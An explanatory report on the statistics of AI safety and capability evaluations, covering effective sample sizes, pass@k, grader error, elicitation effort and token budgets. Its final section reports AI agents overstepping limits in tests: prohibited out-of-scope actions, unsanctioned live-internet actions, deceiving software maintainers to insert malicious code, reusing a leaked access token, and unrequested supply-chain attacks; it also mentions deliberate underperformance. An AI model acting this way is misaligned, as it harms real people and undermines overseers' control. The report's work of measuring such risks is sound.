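Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of answers in the same group, namely the product of their distances from the average score. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives an effective sample size:

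| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

So DROP, the largest of the three, tells evaluators less about a model's average than RACE-H does. (*evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites the threefold figure as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. In Miller's data it comes from different questions about the same passage.)

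Repeated answers to one question also form a group. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each model five attempts per task under each condition. The mathematics benchmark had 12 problems, so each model made 60 attempts per condition. An evaluator who treated these as 60 independent questions would be too confident about how the model does on other problems.

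Clean safety tests have an awkward extra problem. When every score is zero, every distance from the average is zero, so both the ordinary and the clustered formula give a standard error of exactly zero. The evaluators have to get the correlation from somewhere else. If groups have *r* prompts each and the correlation within a group is ρ, a standard approximation is:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*r* − 1)ρ)

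If a test of 1,000 independent prompts finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the prompts are instead 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and results for wordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 180 and the bound rises to 1.6%. If the wordings of each scenario always succeed or fail together, the bound is 3%.

Rewordings are not always near-copies, though. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request often changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so counting every group of rewordings as a single prompt would sometimes be too strict. For capability tasks, METR suggests a compromise in which a family of similar tasks is weighted by the logarithm of its size.

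### Repeated attempts at one task

An attacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*. If they made *n* attempts and saw *c* successes, the unbiased estimate is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

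C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts and *k* = 5, 126 of the 252 possible choices leave out the successful attempt, so the estimate is 0.5.

The more obvious method is to take the observed 10% and calculate 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 0.41. This method's estimates are too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it lowers it. The unbiased estimate is still imprecise. One success in ten is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and so with a pass@5 between about 1% and 95%. The unbiased formula also can't estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts the evaluators made.

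Repeated attempts help an attacker only if he can recognize a success. A hacker knows when he has got into a network, but someone who receives 50 different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may have to try them all, and each trial takes weeks and uses up materials. The 64% figure is badly misleading for that person. The benefit also depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed amount of computation among parallel attempts helped most on questions answered without tools, and least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a codebase.

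METR argues against thresholds that depend on whether a model succeeds at least once, because the results are too noisy. If two teams each give 50 attempts to the model that succeeds on 2% of attempts, they will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. A developer could also rerun the test until it got the verdict it wanted. These are strong reasons to avoid such thresholds, but evaluators can still ask what an attacker with 50 attempts would achieve. They should estimate the success rate from several hundred attempts and use it to calculate the chance of at least one success in 50.

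Other threats require an agent to succeed repeatedly. METR's own tasks are mostly routine steps that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and resist shutdown. An agent that completes each step 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row, so the average success rate is the better measure for these tasks.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

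Three completions are enough to show that the model can do it, at least on a network without active defenders. Its reliability is still very uncertain, because 3 out of 10 is compatible with a success rate from 7% to 65%. If all ten attempts had failed, the exact upper bound on the success rate would have been 26%. (The shortcut 3/*m* gives 30%, because it is less accurate for so few trials.) A model with a 26% success rate would be about 95% likely to succeed at least once in another ten attempts, so ten failures would have been weak evidence that a patient attacker with a budget would fail.

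AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 and several other older models even fewer attempts, only five each at the full budget. Five failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%. The number of completions also doesn't clearly separate Mythos Preview from Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its attempts. If the two were equally good, Mythos Preview would get all three completions by luck about 10% of the time. The number of steps completed is more informative, since Mythos Preview averaged 22 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

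In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, so the increase is weak evidence of progress. Better evidence comes from another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version never finished it, and the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that the earlier version's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way.

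When a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, a dozen attempts can be enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra finished the range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. The earlier bound, applied to failures, implies that a model with 12 successes in 12 runs has a success rate of at least 78%.

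Repeating runs reduces only random error, though. A configuration mistake gave both Astra models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Twelve more runs with the same mistake would have narrowed the interval without correcting the result.

More attempts also don't make up for too few tasks. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Even if those six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, which they are not, the result would show only that the model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. AISI says that a larger set might include long tasks that are easier or harder for models.

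### Sampling risky traffic more heavily

Most user messages have almost no chance of producing a serious failure, so a uniform sample consists mostly of these messages. Stratified sampling divides traffic into slices, samples the risky ones more heavily, and weights each slice's results by its true share of traffic.

Suppose a filter marks 0.1% of traffic as risky. Evaluators test 2,000 messages from this slice and find 20 failures, then test 2,000 from the rest and find none. The estimated rate is:

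0.001 × 1% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.001%, or 1 per 100,000

A uniform sample of 4,000 messages would have included about four risky ones and would almost certainly have found no failures. The evaluators now know a good deal about the risky slice and have 20 failures to study. An attacker would work in that slice, so his chance of success is 1% per attempt, or higher if he finds the worst prompts in it.

But they know much less about the overall rate than the estimate suggests. With no failures in 2,000 trials, the rate in ordinary traffic could be as high as 0.15%. Because ordinary traffic makes up nearly all traffic, the upper bound on the overall rate is also about 0.15%, or 150 times the estimate. The textbook error formula would give a much too narrow interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 per 100,000, because it assigns no uncertainty to a slice with no failures.

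The evaluators would need 300,000 clean trials in the ordinary slice to lower its bound to 1 per 100,000. They might reasonably argue that the filter catches nearly all dangerous messages, which would make the low estimate believable. They can test this claim about the filter by looking for known failures that it missed.

To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, evaluators should sample each slice of traffic in proportion to its share of the total times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the slice's failure rate. If one message in 1,000 is risky, and risky messages fail once in 100 while ordinary ones fail once in a million, about ten of every eleven samples should still go to ordinary messages. Heavy sampling of risky messages is better suited to finding and fixing failures than to estimating how many users will meet one.

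### When the grader is wrong

Nobody can read a million responses, so a model usually grades them. The grader's sensitivity *s* is the share of bad responses it flags, and its false-positive rate *f* is the share of good responses it flags.

Even a grader that seems excellent can overestimate the rate of a rare behavior. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 9 of the 10 bad ones and about 100 of the 99,990 good ones. The flagged rate is about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct.

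If the evaluators know both figures, they can correct for the errors:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With 109 flags per 100,000, this gives back the true rate of 10. The correction is fragile, however, because it subtracts one small number from another that is nearly the same size:

| Actual false-positive rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21 |
| 0.10% | 10 |
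| 0.11% | −1 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in *f* is enough to double the corrected rate or make it negative. To estimate *f* with a standard error that small, people would have to check about 100,000 good responses. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 11.

Checking the flags by hand takes much less work. A person who reads the 109 flagged responses finds the 9 real cases, so evaluators no longer need *f*. The cases the grader missed remain a problem. If people checked 3,000 unflagged responses and found nothing bad, the 3/*m* bound would still allow 100 missed cases per 100,000. Evaluators can measure sensitivity on bad responses collected elsewhere, but an earlier grader often caught those responses, so they are probably easier to detect than the ones that grader missed.

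The flagged rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. OpenAI's grader flagged 3.7 responses per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm, so its false-positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.004%. That is far lower than in the example, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged responses were actually unsafe.

The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts does not show that its graders were correct. Williams and colleagues used the same graders on simulated and real conversations, so the forecasts could match the observed rates very closely even if a grader made the same mistakes on both. They describe their rates as the output of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect. This is often good enough for comparing two models, since false positives cancel if they are equally common for both. But false positives may be more common for the new model if it writes in a style that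 the grader is more likely to wrongly flag.

### How much sampling a decision needs

The sample size follows from what the evaluators want to show:

| Claim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, all clean |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 10 million | 30 million, all clean |
| An attacker with 50 attempts at a task succeeds at most 5% of the time | about 2,900 attempts at that task, all failures |
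| A new model fails half as often as one that fails 10 times per 100,000 | about 470,000 responses from each model |

The last figure comes from Miller's sample-size formula, set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. By that estimate, developers who compare models on a few thousand natural conversations will learn very little about rare harms.

Running the 2,900 attempts is feasible. According to Mathur, GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168. At that price, 2,900 attempts would cost about $490,000, though failed runs might well cost more. METR designed its whole protocol for a budget of a few million dollars. Spending this much on a single range makes sense only if a few failures have already suggested that the model is below the threshold and the decision depends on being sure.

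A pilot study could settle many of the remaining questions about rates. Sampling several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, including reworded versions, would show how much of the variation comes from the prompts, how much comes from chance, and how similar the results are for related prompts. Human checks would measure the grader's errors, and repeating the measurement over several weeks would show how quickly the rate drifts. The study would not determine what rate is acceptable, which depends on how bad the harm is and how many people use the model.

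For capabilities, the missing evidence is mostly about attackers and tasks. Developers could study accounts they have banned for misuse to learn how often people retry and whether they can tell when an answer is right, although the most careful attackers won't be among those accounts. A handful of tasks is enough if results on them predict results on new tasks well enough. AISI could test this by recording a prediction for each new range before running any models on it.

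## How hard to push the model

If evaluators claim that a model can't do something, too little elicitation makes the claim look stronger than it is, because the model may have failed only from a poor prompt or too little time. Extra elicitation makes an estimate of how often users encounter a harm less accurate, because most users use the product as it is.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, allows evaluators to rework their prompts from run to run to reduce refusals when they want an upper bound on an ability. For measuring typical use, it recommends keeping the prompts and the style of interaction close to real use. The setup still has to work, though. If a bug cuts off half of each user's message, the measured rate will reflect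 the bug rather than typical use.

### One model in five conditions

Suppose evaluators give a made-up model the same 100 hacking problems in five conditions, each building on the one before:

| Condition | Problems solved | Whose results it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| The product as shipped | 3 | An ordinary customer |
| The best prompt the evaluators can find | 15 | A customer who keeps rewording requests |
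| Added tools and agent software | 40 | A programmer who builds a hacking agent around the model |
| A helpful-only version with the same tools | 70 | Someone who has found a reliable way past the refusals |
| Fine-tuning on similar problems | 80 | Someone with the weights, suitable training data and money |

Evaluators need to test the shipped product to support a claim about what users experience, and they would also have to replace the hacking problems with real traffic. A low score on the shipped product is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a set of models three times each on Cybench's 39 hacking challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, so it scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, compared with 94.1% for the older GPT-5.5.

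This odd ranking comes from refusals. Both models solved every run they didn't refuse, but Sol refused 106 and solved 11, while GPT-5.5 refused 7 and solved about 110. Sol's 9.4% solve rate is therefore not a measure of its skill. We also can't conclude that Sol would have solved every challenge, because the challenges in those 11 runs may have been easier than the rest.

Testing with the best prompt shows what a persistent customer could get from the model without special software. Agent software, also called scaffolding, runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. Testing with scaffolding shows what a competent outsider could build. These tools belong in a rate estimate only if customers use them. For a coding agent, they are part of the product, so leaving them out would distort the rate.

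Most capability thresholds concern how dangerous the model would be if its refusals failed, which testing the helpful-only version measures. Comparing its results with those from the previous condition also shows roughly how much the refusals prevent. In the example, they prevent 30 of the programmer's 70 successes.

Fine-tuning the model tests what people could do with its weights if they were stolen or openly released. This condition is the hardest to interpret, because training on similar problems can teach the model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had. The difference may not matter much when assessing the risk of theft by a wealthy state, which could do the same training. But a score of 80 after fine-tuning is mostly irrelevant to the risk from the product's customers, who can't retrain the model.

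### Which failures to fix

Much of the current advice on elicitation resembles guidelines that METR published in March 2024. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work first. It had three reasons for not relying on the model's current performance: someone may steal or retrain the model, users of a popular product will try many approaches, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test without removing the underlying ability.

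Evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with software that lets it run commands and manage long tasks. They then run it on development tasks, read the records to see what went wrong, and try to fix it. Only after that do they run it on separate test tasks. METR sorts the failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
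|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix every one | Fix every one, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: a fix helps here but may hurt elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it exhausts its budget | Fix at least the main ones, or treat them as spurious | Leave them, unless treating them as spurious |

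If evaluators leave real failures alone at the end, their own knowledge doesn't raise the score. If they saw the model misunderstand a network protocol and added a paragraph about that protocol to the prompt, the score would partly measure what they know. METR suggests that a failure of conduct is probably spurious if an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct it and the model keeps erring in the same direction, such as by always assuming a task should be easier than it is.

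Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate a model's ability. This may have happened when OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. It is better to fix the refusals and rerun those tasks than to assume their results.

Evaluators can stop working on the development tasks when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. They then write a report explaining each failed test run. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning they don't expect another team to do much better, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough.

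METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this scheme or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as it expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It acknowledged in *Resources* that misclassified failures could raise or lower the estimate. It also described the work as labor-intensive, but hoped that a small, experienced team could finish it within a month.

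The line between real and spurious failures has also moved since then. One of METR's examples of a real failure was that a model struggled to fit everything it needed to remember from a long task into the limited text it could process at once. Evaluators now routinely use compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary. A failure therefore counts as real only until someone finds an easy fix, which is a good reason to date the declaration and repeat the test.

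### Tuning without fooling oneself

Separate test tasks matter because evaluators who try many prompts will find one that does well by luck. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts on 50 tasks, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. On average, the best prompt will score about 63% on those tasks but 50% on new ones.

According to the International Network, tuning and reporting on the same data is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for informal exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. These proportions are awkward for dangerous capabilities because good tasks are scarce. A suite of 60 tasks would leave about 15 for the final score, which would then have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. The Network says the absolute sizes of the sets matter more than the percentages.

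AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a similar checklist. The researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks between tuning and test data, and look for egregious failures. They also report the techniques that didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat them.

AISI says, citing research it doesn't name, that elicitation can improve performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* explains this unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique helps a model as much as ten times the training compute would, its gain is ten. Gains as large as AISI's estimate would mean that a model could look safely below a threshold and then, with only better prompts and tools, perform like one trained with much more compute. The 5- to 20-fold range shouldn't be used as a general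 conversion rate, though, because some tasks respond to extra effort far more than others.

### What a larger budget buys

Evaluators can easily vary and count one kind of effort, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write on a task. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this token budget matters. Their main experiment covered three generations of two model families: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six models used the same agent software, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

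They compared performance at the budget that published evaluations typically use with performance at a larger one. Where typical budgets span a range, the table gives the top of it:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
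| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so the averages are a poor guide to how much any one model would gain. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

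The gains are hard to compare because the token budgets grew by very different amounts. HealthBench scores hardly changed with a budget about 600 times as large, so more tokens probably don't help much with that kind of task, at least in this setup. TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with a budget only 37% larger. That is roughly 9 points per tenfold increase, not far below FrontierMath's rate, and all six models were still improving when the test ended. The small gain on TerminalBench reflects the small increase in its budget.

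Telling the model whether its answers were correct raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. A test should include this feedback if the attackers in the threat model would get it, as hackers usually do.

McFadyen and colleagues also gave full credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can achieve, but a user who takes the last answer would often do worse. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

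Cyber tasks show the largest effects with the clearest bearing on safety. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to change a decision about a threshold. AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

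A fixed budget is especially misleading for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most important in a threat model. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

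AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, counted in the time a human would need. For the strongest models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the upward trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. An evaluator who keeps the token cap constant so that results stay comparable will therefore understate the ability of new models more than that of old ones.

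### When to stop

Evaluators can't try everything, so they need a reason to stop. The best reason, as described earlier, is that they have tried harder than the people in the threat model could. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as using a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the people the developer can't trust. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing, so the stand-in has to match them on all three.

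Computing power is often the easiest of these to match, while expertise, especially a state's, is much harder. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. A lone criminal could afford hundreds of them, so a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens is hard to defend as a model of any serious attacker. Saving money is a weak reason to stop there, since five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,600 at $10 a run.

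### Reading the curve

Another approach is to plot the score against effort and stop when it levels off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way, by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget, or cap:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

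The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they describe anything below 1 as weak growth. To meet that standard, the last doubling of tokens must add less than 0.3 points, which is a demanding test when there are few runs. On FrontierMath, each curve for one model and one type of feedback rests on 60 attempts, so a single lucky success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, makes growth 5.5, and can determine whether the curve counts as flat.

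A flat curve also shows the effect of only one kind of effort. Better tools might still help a great deal even if more tokens no longer do. In AISI's data on The Last Ones, the scores of both the oldest and newest models leveled off. The oldest appeared to be stuck near the bottom, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. If a model underperforms on purpose, its score may stay flat however hard the evaluators try.

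Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts produce 2 successes at an average cost of $2 per attempt, 25 at $10, and 30 at $50. The cost per success is then $100, $40, and $167. A criminal who wants as many break-ins as possible for his money would choose the $10 budget, so that is a sensible stopping point for estimating the threat he poses. A government after one particular target would pay $50 per attempt for the higher success rate, and a test that stopped at $10 would miss some of what that government could do.

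### Margins and second teams

Because tools may improve after the test, METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation, or that outsiders make with stolen weights. METR tried to estimate how large the margin should be from agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It thought its choice of tasks might have exaggerated the gains, but that people with access to the weights could probably achieve larger ones. Those models are now too old for the estimates to be of much use.

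In AISI's tests, a budget 20 times as large let frontier models handle tasks seven times as long. Evaluators who had used the smaller budget would have needed a sevenfold margin just to cover what anyone could get from the same model by paying for longer runs. A margin that wide would cause many false alarms if applied to every model. It is better to run the longer test and use the margin only for what nobody can test yet, such as next year's agent software.

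Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also want companies to build margins into their thresholds, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. They add that companies may have to update their safeguards when agent software improves, even if the model stays the same.

A second team, working independently, can check the first team's claim that no easy improvement remains. Suppose the first team scored 20%. If the second team reaches 22%, the claim looks sound. If it reaches 45%, the first team stopped too early, and its estimates for other models deserve less trust too. The two teams need different tools and ideas, or they may repeat each other's mistakes. Secrecy makes this harder to arrange. As *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes, methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities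 could be sensitive to share.

### Whether enough effort makes any model look dangerous

Critics can object that every model fails if elicitation is unlimited. An expert could write most of an exploit into the prompt, or fine-tune a weak model on worked solutions until it reproduces them. If elicitation guarantees success, the result provides no information about the model.

The objection is correct about effort that works equally well on safe and dangerous models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, provides a way to calculate how much this matters. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a testing campaign produces the harmful result with a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so with a safe one. A success multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by *q*₁/*q*₀. A failure multiplies them by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With Kaur's illustrative rates:

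| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Effect of a success on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 1/9 |
| 90% | 85% | × 1.06 | × 2/3 |
| 90% | 90% | none | none |

All three campaigns break a dangerous model 90% of the time, so evaluators can't tell a useful test from a useless one by its success rate against such models. To estimate *q*₁, evaluators also need a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a model is safe.

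Evaluators can roughly estimate how much the model contributed by repeating the whole procedure with an older, weaker model. If three months of expert work produces a working exploit with both models, the experts probably contributed most of the result. If it produces one only with the new model, that is evidence of the new model's capability, despite the enormous effort. Evaluators can also measure uplift directly by comparing the result with what the same experts achieve in three months without any model.

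The threat model also limits how much elicitation effort is needed. Evaluators don't have to consider what a million hours of expert work could extract if no attacker has that much time. Fine-tuning on worked solutions is relevant only if the attacker could get those solutions, and an attacker who already has them may not need the model. So the objection justifies rejecting careless elicitation, but it doesn't undermine a test that matches a realistic attacker and includes a comparison model.

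### Finding out how much effort is enough

The most useful evidence would come from models that have been public for a year. Researchers could measure each model's elicitation gap, the difference between the score its developer reported before release and the best score anyone has since obtained from it on the same tasks. METR suggested checks of this kind in 2024. If researchers did this for 20 models, and the next model resembled them, its gap would have only about a 5% chance of exceeding the largest of the 20. Safety margins could then be based on measured errors.

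Testing evaluators on models with deliberately hidden abilities could show how well they uncover what a model can do. METR proposed using "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A laboratory could give a team several models, some with a hidden ability and some without it, and not say which are which. The results would give estimates of *q*₁, *q*₀ and how much work it usually takes to uncover the ability.

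AISI is also developing ways to predict the results of long runs from short ones. It could publish a forecast of a model's score at 50 million tokens based on runs of up to 5 million, then do the longer runs to check it. If such forecasts proved accurate for several new models in a row, evaluators could stop early on most tasks and use the saved compute on those where scores are still rising.

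## When the model's own conduct is the danger

Asking whether a model can do something is a suitable test for catastrophic misuse because attackers search for whatever works. It is less suitable when the danger is that an AI agent will take a severe, possibly catastrophic action nobody asked for. The agent encounters the situations its work brings up, rather than prompts chosen to produce the worst behavior, so the risk depends on how often it encounters a situation in which it might overstep and how often it then does.

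Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set research priorities along these lines in the second Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors. For biological weapons, they ask for studies of uplift and for risk thresholds. For image-based abuse of children, they ask how often it happens. For loss of control, they ask for assessments of the capabilities and propensities that could undermine human control.

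As with misuse, the first question is ability, and there is little doubt that the strongest models have it. Both Astra models finished Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made this easier, including the absence of human defenders and a major Windows protection that AISI had turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, with no instructions beyond the objective. The danger is that a model able to do this when told to might also do it on its own.

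### Ten runs out of 122

Minor overstepping in tests is common. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

A more serious case came to light in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

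Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 7% |

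So the 8% depends on which models AISI ran. The figure would have been about 21% if AISI had run only Mythos 5, and zero if it had left out Mythos 5 and Sol.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Without the Mythos runs, Sol might have had no incident, or a different one.

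The test conditions were far from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and had given the agents open internet access to download tools. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain what they could use the internet for. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This error can't fully explain the behavior, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

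The 8% does describe one real setting, AISI's own testing in that configuration. That setting matters because evaluators and developers give the most capable models long, hard tasks with some safeguards off, and in July real people were affected. An evaluator planning a similar test of Mythos 5 would be wise to assume that one run in five might go wrong and to build the containment for that rate.

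### A simulated attack in 29% of runs

AISI then tested whether newer models would do something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers were off again, but this time other AI models simulated all the tools and websites, so the agents couldn't reach any real system.

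These percentages come from simulated runs of a difficult hacking task in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. AISI built the scenario from known incidents in which models had misbehaved. That is a sensible way to look for a problem, but it means the percentages can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents attack anyone.

How often Astra showed the behavior depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In AISI's test, as reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra, the behavior appeared in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. It isn't clear why the card has 12% where the later report has 29.2%. AISI may have changed the scenarios in between, or counted different things. A reader could conclude from the 29.2% alone that Astra is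 reckless, or from the 0.4% alone that it follows clear rules fairly well, and either conclusion would be right for some set of instructions.

Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases. It received an automated reply telling it to use its judgment, and it sometimes went ahead even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have said no, so the test may overstate the danger in supervised work. But an agent left running overnight may realistically get an automated reply or none at all.

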